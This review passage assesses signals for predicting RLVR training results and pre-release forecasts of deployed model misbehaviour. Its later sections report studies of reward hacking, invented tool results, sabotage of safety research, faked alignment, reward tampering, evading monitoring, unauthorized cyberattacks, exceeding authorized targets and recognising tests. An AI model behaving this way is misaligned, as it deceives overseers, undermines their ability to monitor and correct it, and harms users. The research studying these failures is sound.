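A single RLVR run can take days, so a developer choosing among several starting models needs to predict which one will do best without training them all. During a run, the developer also has to decide when to stop and which checkpoint to keep. A signal helps with these decisions only if it predicts later benchmark scores better than a simpler baseline, such as the starting model's accuracy or a rule of always keeping the last checkpoint.

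### Scores after supervised fine-tuning

Developers often start RLVR from the supervised checkpoint with the highest pass@1. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues tested how well that score predicts performance after RLVR in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct with different numbers of examples and passes over the data, ran GRPO on each version, and then measured average pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks. In a second set of experiments, they kept the training procedure the same and varied the examples, for instance by using only the shortest or only the longest solutions.

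The table shows the rank correlation between each signal and the final score. A correlation of 1 means that the versions are in the same order by both measures.

| What varied | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amount of fine-tuning | Llama | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| | Mistral | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

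Held-out loss is higher when the model assigns lower probability to worked solutions it didn't train on. More passes over the same examples kept raising pass@1 but eventually raised held-out loss too, which is ordinary supervised overfitting. The overtrained versions gained less from RLVR. Held-out loss can't be used to rank versions trained on different datasets, because it also depends on how much the datasets differ from each other. Pass@64 doesn't have this problem, and it probably predicts gains from RLVR because RLVR can reinforce a correct answer only after some rollout contains it.

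Predicting the final score is harder than ranking the versions. Kang and colleagues fitted a line to half of the versions and used it to predict the rest. Among Mistral versions that differed in the amount of fine-tuning, held-out loss explained 79% of the variation in final scores, pass@64 explained 57% and pass@1 about 29%. The first two figures have standard errors of 26 and 32 points. Fitting the line also requires RLVR runs on at least a few of the candidates. Each final score was the best result from several runs and checkpoints, so it includes some luck. The researchers left a third model, Qwen3-4B, out of these comparisons because its final score was nearly the same however they fine-tuned it.

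Other projects have also found that a supervised checkpoint with a higher score can do worse in reinforcement learning. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model corrects the student's own attempts. The fine-tuned model started with a slightly higher average score than the distilled one (37.75 compared with 37.02) but finished almost 12 points lower after reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model collapsed during reinforcement learning when it started from 1 or 16 passes of fine-tuning, but not from 8. The 16-pass checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the 8-pass one, which the developers had picked based on its pass@k and answer length.

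More fine-tuning can also help. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), results after reinforcement learning improved with longer fine-tuning, up to about 3,000 steps. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to checkpoints from early in pretraining, reports that the starting model's performance does predict whether the training will work. So pass@1 seems useful for ruling out models too weak to learn from their own attempts, but less useful for choosing among competent ones.

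### Entropy before training

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, found a case in which pass@1 ranked the checkpoints almost backwards. They fine-tuned a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model on 5,000 programming problems and selected five Qwen checkpoints and four DeepSeek checkpoints, saved after between 1 and 5.8 passes. They trained each checkpoint with 400 steps of GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt and three random seeds. Entropy is in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the pass@10 columns show the peak during GRPO on 40 test problems.

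| Passes of fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: entropy before | Pass@1 before | Peak pass@10 | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B: entropy before | Peak pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.399 | 0.861 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.274 | 0.891 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | – | – |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.285 | 0.881 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.185 | 0.888 |

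Their explanation is that low entropy leads to groups with identical rewards, which produce no update. If the chance of success is $p$, a group of eight has identical rewards with probability

$$p^8+(1-p)^8$$

The expected share of groups with no success exceeds one half once $p$ drops below 0.083. In one run from the 5.8-pass Qwen checkpoint, pass@1 fell to 0.085 by step 50 and to 0.020 by step 200, at which point 85% of groups would contain no success. The DeepSeek checkpoints started with a pass@1 of at least 0.351, so they were never close to the threshold, and long fine-tuning didn't harm them. But the threshold couldn't have identified the bad Qwen checkpoint in advance, because that checkpoint started further above it than any other Qwen checkpoint.

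Entropy didn't beat simpler signals either. Its rank correlation with peak pass@10 was +0.69 on the Qwen model, while that of pass@1 was −0.75, so pass@1 was slightly more informative once you knew that higher values predicted a lower peak. The number of fine-tuning passes ordered all five averages correctly. The entropy measurement covers only the model's uncertainty at the point where its answer begins, so it takes very little compute but could easily miss variety later in the answer.

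Aphale and Liu suggest flagging checkpoints with entropy below 0.18 and then watching how fast entropy falls during the first 150 steps of GRPO. With one seed, the 3.8-pass checkpoint looked fine by both measures. Its entropy was 0.192, and it lost 28% of its entropy in those steps, compared with 24% for the best checkpoint. But its peak pass@10 was 0.585, lower than that of two checkpoints that looked worse by those measures.

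The size of the reversal is uncertain too. When the researchers re-tested the trained Qwen models with 128 answers per problem, pass@10 was 0.597 for the 1-pass model and 0.553 for the 5.8-pass model, a gap of 4 points instead of 33. The gap shrank partly because this test compared final models instead of peaks, but in the earlier evaluation the 1-pass model stayed close to its peak until the end. Pass@64 before training ranged only from 0.897 to 0.932 across the five checkpoints, so the best predictor in Kang's experiments would have been little help here.

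### Which problems will improve

Some forecasts concern individual problems instead of the average score. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) compared 18 models that various groups had trained from two base models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. The comparison covers problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of its attempts. The gain on a problem is the rise in its success rate.

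To find out how predictable these gains are, Duan split the runs from each base model into two halves, averaged the gains within each half, and computed the correlation $r$ between the halves. The reliability $R$ of the average over all runs, and the highest correlation that any signal could be expected to reach with that average, are

$$R=\frac{2r}{1+r},\qquad \rho_{\max}=\sqrt{R}$$

For example, $r=0.68$ gives a maximum of 0.90. The measured maximum was about 0.9 for both base models, so independent runs mostly agree on which problems improve. A single run is much less predictable, because the shared pattern accounts for only 28% or 36%, depending on the base model, of the variation in its gains.

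Duan then tried to predict the gains of one run at a time. The best guide was another model trained from the same base model by a different group:

| Signal | R1-Distill, same baseline | R1-Distill, separate baselines | Qwen2.5-Math, same baseline | Qwen2.5-Math, separate baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gains of another trained model | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| success rate of a larger model | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
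| best signal from the base model | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The comparison with separate baselines is fairer. If the base model happens to do badly on a problem when Duan samples its answers, both trained models seem to have gained on that problem. Measuring the two gains against different sets of base-model answers removes this shared error. The other trained model is still the better predictor, but by a smaller margin. Combining all the signals available before training didn't help, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.17 on the same baseline.

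A developer can therefore get a rough idea of which problems a new run will fix by sampling a few dozen answers per problem from the base model and from one existing checkpoint. The checkpoint has to come from the same base model, because average gains on the two base models had a correlation of only 0.25. This method doesn't predict how large the overall improvement will be.

### Choosing a checkpoint from the training log

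*Don't stop me now* (2026) distinguishes two ways of choosing a checkpoint with a validation set. In post-hoc selection, training runs for a fixed time and the developer keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score. In patience-based early stopping, training ends when the score hasn't improved for a set number of evaluations. Early stopping saves compute but can end a run too soon, since test scores sometimes keep rising long after training reward has levelled off. Developers identify this saturation step too late to use it as a stopping point.

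Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, propose a method that needs no validation set:

1. During training, record the reward and token probabilities of every rollout. Their runs used 8 questions per step and 8 rollouts per question.
2. Compute the uncertainty of each rollout as $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, where $T$ is its length, and average this over the rollouts for each question.
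3. For each checkpoint, collect the questions from the 100 steps before it, which makes 800 questions.
4. Keep the most uncertain few percent. At 3%, that leaves 24 questions.
5. Average the rewards on those questions, and choose the checkpoint with the highest average.

If the cube problem were among the 24 and six of its eight rollouts ended in 72, it would contribute 0.75 to the average. The idea is that success on questions the model is unsure about is better evidence of its ability than success on easy ones. The method takes almost no extra compute, but an average over 24 questions can have a standard error of up to 10 points. The average also reflects the model's performance over the preceding 100 steps rather than at the checkpoint itself.

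Nguyen and colleagues trained three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on three mathematics datasets, with three seeds each, and tested the selected checkpoints on four harder benchmarks. Their method came first in 20 of the 36 comparisons by their count, which includes ties. Selecting by validation reward came first in none of the 12 comparisons for models trained on DeepScaleR, one of the three datasets. They conclude that their method outperforms validation.

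Their method beats validation reward by an average of 1.4 points across all 36 comparisons. About 60% of that lead comes from AMC 2023, a test with no more than 50 problems, where one of the validation results had a standard deviation of 13.9 points across seeds. Without that test, the lead is 0.8 points. The researchers also gave their method an advantage by tuning the percentage in step 4 on MATH-500, one of the four benchmarks. They did no such tuning for validation reward.

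Selecting checkpoints by validation reward was on average 0.2 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. One likely reason is that the validation problems came from the same source as the training problems. Two of the three datasets contain grade-school problems, while the tests are mostly competition problems. This can't fully explain the result, because validation did especially badly on DeepScaleR, which consists of competition problems. With checkpoints this similar and only three seeds, noise could easily account for the rest. These results are a reason not to trust small differences in validation reward, especially when the intended use is unlike the validation set, but they don't show that validation is generally a bad method.

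### Fitting a curve to early scores

For long runs, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit a curve to early validation scores and extend it. If $C$ is the compute used so far, the predicted score is

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ the steepness. Every 100 steps they sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 held-out problems. That keeps the sampling error below half a point, but in runs with 768 rollouts per step it adds about a fifth to the number of answers the model has to generate.

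The study's largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half closely matched the scores in the second half and put the ceiling at 0.645. Three repeats of a smaller run suggested an error of about ±0.02 in such ceiling estimates. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse, predicting a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 when the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500.

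But there was little left to predict. According to the fitted curve, the model had already made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% after 100,000. The score would rise by at most 3 points in that interval, so predicting no change would have been nearly as accurate.

Curves like these are more useful for comparing training methods. According to the published fits, a run with a batch size of 512 had made about 65% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, while one with a batch size of 2,048 had made only 15%. The larger batch had the higher ceiling, 0.645 compared with 0.605, so a developer who compared early scores would have picked the wrong batch size.

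The formula can't forecast overfitting or collapse, because its curve only rises towards its ceiling. One of the GRPO runs became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues linked such failures to truncated rollouts, which are answers that hit the length limit. At a batch size of 768, training typically became unstable when 10–15% of rollouts were truncated. In the stable 8-billion-parameter runs, fewer than 5% of rollouts were truncated for more than 90% of training.

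An accurate forecast of the validation score may not predict how well the model does on other benchmarks. The validation problems were held out from the training set, and in runs with small batches, scores on them kept improving after scores on other benchmarks had stalled. Entropy followed nearly the same path at batch sizes of 768 and 2,048, so it didn't reveal that the larger batch gave much better benchmark results.

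Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, applied the method directly to benchmarks. They trained Qwen3-14B once on mathematics and once on mathematics and code. They fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of each run: the S-shaped curve, and a simpler one in which the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. They then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The two formulas were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, so a good early fit didn't show which would predict the later scores. After that, the mathematics run followed the straight line more closely, while the mixed run levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted.

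Both formulas' forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. The fitted ceilings were especially unstable. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, measuring compute in GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 48.5%, while measuring it in training steps gave 38.0%.

Developers may also be able to forecast the trained model's weights. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that weights change almost linearly during training, and *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) matched the performance of full runs by extrapolating the weights from roughly the first 15% of steps. Unlike with a fitted curve, a developer can test the predicted model immediately on any benchmark. If the early updates teach the model to exploit the verifier, though, extrapolating them will presumably make the exploitation worse.

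### The signals compared

| Signal | Cost | Demonstrated use | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 after fine-tuning | a few answers per problem | rules out models that are too weak | ranked Qwen2.5-Coder-3B checkpoints almost backwards |
| held-out loss | one pass over held-out solutions | ranks amounts of fine-tuning on one dataset | can't compare different datasets |
| pass@64 after fine-tuning | at least 64 answers per problem | ranks supervised checkpoints and datasets in mathematics | nearly equal for coding checkpoints that turned out differently |
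| entropy before training | one model call per prompt | flags heavily fine-tuned checkpoints of one model | missed a bad checkpoint, and no better than counting passes |
| gains of another trained model | dozens of answers per problem from two models | predicts which rarely solved problems will improve | doesn't carry over to another base model |
| reward on uncertain questions | almost none | slightly better checkpoints for models up to 1 billion parameters | small lead, partly tuned on a test set |
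| fitted curve | about half the run, plus regular evaluation | forecasts scores at twice the compute, mainly in mathematics | can't predict a decline, and ceilings are unstable |
| share of truncated rollouts | none | warns of instability | threshold comes from one set-up and depends on batch size |

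## Which measurements predict failures after deployment?

The signals in the previous section forecast benchmark scores. To show that a measurement forecasts failures after deployment, researchers have to record it before the model's release, count the failures afterwards, and check that it predicted them better than a simpler forecast, such as assuming that the new model will fail as often as the old one. The simpler forecast can be hard to beat because successive models from one developer behave alike in many ways.

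Very few studies come close to this standard. Most records of real use are private, and there are few releases to compare. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a useless measure has about a 4% chance of ranking them correctly. If a researcher tries seven unrelated useless measures, the chance that at least one ranks them correctly is about 26%.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

The most thorough test comes from a team at OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimate how often a new model will misbehave by having it continue real conversations:

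1. Sample recent conversations with the current model at random, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a grading model label every response for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses it flags is the forecast.
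5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Because the prompts come from real use, the method avoids most of the difference between test prompts and users' prompts, but it doesn't remove the grader's errors. The same grader scores both the forecast and the outcome, so if it misses some form of misbehaviour, both rates will be too low and the forecast will still look accurate.

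The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models in the series. It tracks 20 behaviours. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hateful text or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without having seen the outcomes, but made those for the earlier models in hindsight.

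The simulation was compared with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the harmful-content categories, which gives 27 changes in rate over three releases. In 13 of these, the rate in deployment changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Over all 27 changes, the simulation got 20 right and the difficult prompts got 16.

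Three of the five extra successes came from one category, extremism. No model failed any of the difficult prompts on extremism, so that test couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without this category, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10.

A much simpler rule, that each category will reverse its previous change, would also have done well. Hate, for example, went up with GPT-5.1, down with GPT-5.2 and up again with GPT-5.4. Eight of the 13 large changes came with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the rule and the simulation each predict the right direction for seven of them. The rule was chosen after looking at the results, so it may well fail on future models. But its success here shows that 13 comparisons are too few to establish how good the method is.

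### How accurate were the forecast rates?

The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results Williams and colleagues published, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
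| presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5 and that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. Forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across all the releases.

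That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some of these behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the previous model's rates. Their median errors are also nearly equal, at factors of 1.47 and 1.53.

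The simulation did best on the behaviours that changed most. Its forecast was more accurate than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This is useful because developers most need to know about large changes. However, the comparison favours the simulation, since a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours picked because they changed.

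The researchers registered their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance, so readers can check how the forecasts fared. Each p-value below is the probability of a lead at least as large as the one observed if neither forecast were better.

| Version of the forecasts | Compared with previous rates | Compared with difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
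| final, after correcting two errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team changed the simulation between the first and second versions to make it more realistic. Both errors were in the comparison forecasts. The team found them only after seeing the outcomes, so it doesn't treat the last row as confirmatory. Only the first row meets the standard of a forecast fixed before release, and in that row the simulation didn't clearly beat either alternative.

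### Calculator hacking

Of the 20 behaviours, "calculator hacking" is the most like verifier exploitation. The model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had run a search. This began with GPT-5.1 and was that model's most common misaligned behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations after the model's release, and say it would have found the behaviour if run beforehand. They consider this limited evidence that the audit works, since it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

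They class it as reward hacking but don't identify a training reward that caused it. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write only that the model "learned to invoke search superficially". Rewarding the model for using the search tool, whether or not the search helped, could produce this behaviour, but neither work shows that OpenAI's training included such a reward.

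Calculator hacking was also the behavior for which the simulation's forecast was most wrong. The forecast for GPT-5.4 implied that it would become much rarer than in the previous model, but its rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, which removed any error caused by unrepresentative prompts. Most of the error remained, so it came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They suspect the software that generated the responses, which wasn't the software used for real traffic. Without such differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

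### Conversations the simulation leaves out

The main study excludes traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, from developers who build on OpenAI's models, and from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It also excludes temporary chats, employees' chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Models have tests to tamper with when they work as programming agents, so the results provide little evidence about that kind of exploitation. The study simulates only one response per conversation, although the researchers saw no clear benefit from simulating more in early trials.

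Very rare failures can't be predicted either. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages, or about 1 in 35,000 for unknown kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers assume that their audit notices anything that appears at least 10 times. At the 1 in 35,000 rate, a set of 700,000 conversations would contain 20 cases on average, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than 10.

Agents are difficult to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other things that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the result of each action. This second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the time of that session, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services.

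They tested this on about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to say which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.4 in the simulation roughly matched those in real sessions. This shows the simulation can reproduce the behaviour of a model already in use, which is easier than forecasting a new one. The team also made forecasts for GPT-5.5, and comparing them with that model's real sessions would be a proper test.

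### Forecasts from public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its users' conversations, so the team tested whether public ones could be used instead. They used WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that people let researchers publish in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

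Sheahan and Carroll describe a broader version with five models and 19 behaviours. It detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though the old conversations came from models that didn't do this. But its forecasts were rough, with 95% falling within a factor of 11 of the true rate, and errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most connected with agents. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, which makes them very different from a long programming session.

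They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models that both methods covered, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations (rank correlation 0.97). The two methods could share the same flaws, and nobody can check either ranking against real behaviour without the other companies' usage data.

### Exploitation learned in production training

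Deployment simulation measures misbehaviour without identifying its cause. Other studies start from a known cause, exploitation of a training reward, and examine what else changes in the model.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in synthetic documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming environments from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to such cheating. The model learned to exploit them, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious actors and pretending to share its developers' goals. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

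Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it kept misbehaving in agentic tasks. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last, called inoculation prompting, reduced the broader misalignment by 75–90% even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. This is presumably because a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to treat its cheating as breaking rules.

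If that explanation is right, teaching the model that cheating is compatible with good behaviour might work without an inoculation prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking this way. The model then went through reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs. The documents did not stop misalignment from spreading, so the benefit of inoculation prompting seems to depend on more than what a model learns from documents about cheating.

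*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a larger experiment at Anthropic, in which researchers trained Hacker-Opus, a model the same size as the company's Opus models, on 80 production environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it behaved well where there was no clear grader.

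These experiments used models that were deliberately trained badly, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary training has such effects. But they show how a test before release could miss those effects. A developer who tested the first model only in chat, or Hacker-Opus only on tasks without a visible grader, would have wrongly predicted good behaviour.

### A reward for goblins

One exploited reward affected a publicly released model, with much milder results. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI later traced the habit to a reward for sounding like ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than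 other answers to the same problem.

This wasn't strictly RLVR, since the reward judged style instead of correctness, but the policy exploited an error in the grader in the same way. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. Training applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training examples reinforced the habit.

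Users' complaints about the model's overfamiliar tone led to the first investigation, and a researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins in its responses asked that the investigation cover those too. No evaluation measured them. The case shows that a reward error can affect behavior beyond the prompts where it was applied in training, and that a developer may only find out after several releases.

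### Exploitation rates in system cards

Developers publish tests of new models in documents called system cards, and some of these now include exploitation rates. Anthropic (2026), in its card for Claude Opus 4.6, lists reward hacking among the things it investigates before release. *Reward Hacking*, a web page summarizing the card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, compares the two models on impossible tasks:

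| Impossible tasks | Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| programming | no warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| programming | told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| operating a computer | neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| operating a computer | told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every row. Testing whether users also saw less cheating would require counting it in their own sessions with both models, and neither the company nor users seem to have published such a count.

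Rates like these don't measure how often failures occur in use, because most real tasks are possible. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that the model attempted actions users hadn't asked for, but at low absolute rates. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported results from a later test with difficult or impossible tasks, built after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, while Astra did so in 0%. This is a large improvement, but it is weaker evidence about failures OpenAI hasn't seen yet, because the company already knew about the failure being tested.

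After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and has worked on removing training environments that reward misbehaviour.

OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running agent after incidents and turned the observed failures into tests. It reports that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring and changed the model's training in the same period, so it is hard to know how well the test scores alone would have predicted production behaviour.

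Another problem is that models can recognize most such tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or from real use. It labelled all the transcripts from reward-hacking tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Reasoning about oversight appeared in 76% of the transcripts from reward-hacking tests and 0.12% of those from real use. These results don't prove that the model would have acted differently in real use, but they make it risky to assume that it wouldn't have.

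### Patches that pass the tests

In programming, a more public outcome is whether a project's maintainers accept the code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. The patches covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch.

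Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and they approved 68% of them. METR divided the models' approval rates by this figure, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, approval was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test score, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

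Maintainers approved 68% of the human patches, but there were only 47, so the margin of error is about 13 points either way. Even if the true rate were 55%, the gap would still be more than 15 points. METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests also seems reasonable, because the tests had rejected a valid patch on only 1 of the 27 issues METR checked.

Maintainers rejected patches for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or failing to fix the problem. Only the last two clearly count as wrong answers that the verifier accepted, because the tests were never meant to measure style. The two kinds of score can also rank models differently. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, yet GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

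METR found weak evidence that the gap between test scores and approval was growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than approval, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The trend reversed in one of the three projects.

The reviews were also hypothetical. The issues were old, maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks, and the models couldn't revise their patches after feedback. The newest model tested dates from 2025, and OpenAI has since stopped using this benchmark, as it explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. In METR's earlier, smaller comparison, *Research Update* (2025), its own staff judged patches for 18 tasks. Both studies measure how far tests overstate usefulness, but neither compared a model before and after RLVR, so they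 don't show whether training widened the gap.

### Merging as an outcome

Records of real merges are plentiful. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) by five agents on GitHub. Projects merged 71.5% of them, with rates ranging from 82.6% for OpenAI Codex to 43.0% for GitHub Copilot. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used another sample and found the highest rate for Claude, which ranked third in the first study.

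Merge rates differ for many reasons besides the quality of the code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 717 cases closely and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejections. Another 31.2% resulted from the project's workflow, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Projects typically merged Codex's changes with little discussion, while Copilot's more often went through a reviewer. Codex's high rate may therefore partly reflect lighter review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) compares agents with humans inside the same repositories to separate differences between projects from differences between authors.

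A merge isn't good proof that code works either, because acceptance also depends on who submitted the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an earlier study of 659,501 pull requests, in which an author's previous dealings with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than the presence of tests did. Tracking how long the code survives doesn't settle whether it works, because *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that the result depends on how researchers measure survival.

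One study, *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026), links the strength of the checks in agents' tests to whether their pull requests are merged. Banik classified 86,156 changes to test files by agents and found that 80.2% contained weak checks or no explicit checks. After adjusting for the agent, the size of the change and other factors, pull requests with strong checks had 1.28 times the odds of being merged. For a typical pull request with a 70% chance of being merged, that corresponds to a chance of about 75%. Without the adjustment, pull requests with strong checks were merged less often, so the result depends on the statistical model. The prevalence of weak checks also matters for training, because tests that check almost nothing would make very poor verifiers.

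### Which measures has anyone tested against use?

None of the usual measures of overfitting in RLVR has passed a test that includes all the parts described at the start of this section. The table gives the closest evidence for each measure.

| Measure | Closest evidence from use | What a proper test still needs |
|---|---|---|
| train-test gap | none found | failure rates in use for runs with different gaps |
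| entropy | none found | failure rates in use for checkpoints with equal pass@1 |
| pass@k | none found | results from a system that makes many attempts and checks them |
| scores on unlike tasks | indirect: forecasts get worse as prompts get less like real use | the same scores for several released models |
| verifier gap | maintainers reject many patches that pass tests | real merges, and models from before and after RLVR |
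| exploitation benchmarks | one company reports that improving on them helped, another that its auditing gave no warning | exploitation rates in users' sessions |
| deployment simulation | forecasts compared with rates in use over three releases | a clear lead over previous rates, and results for agents |

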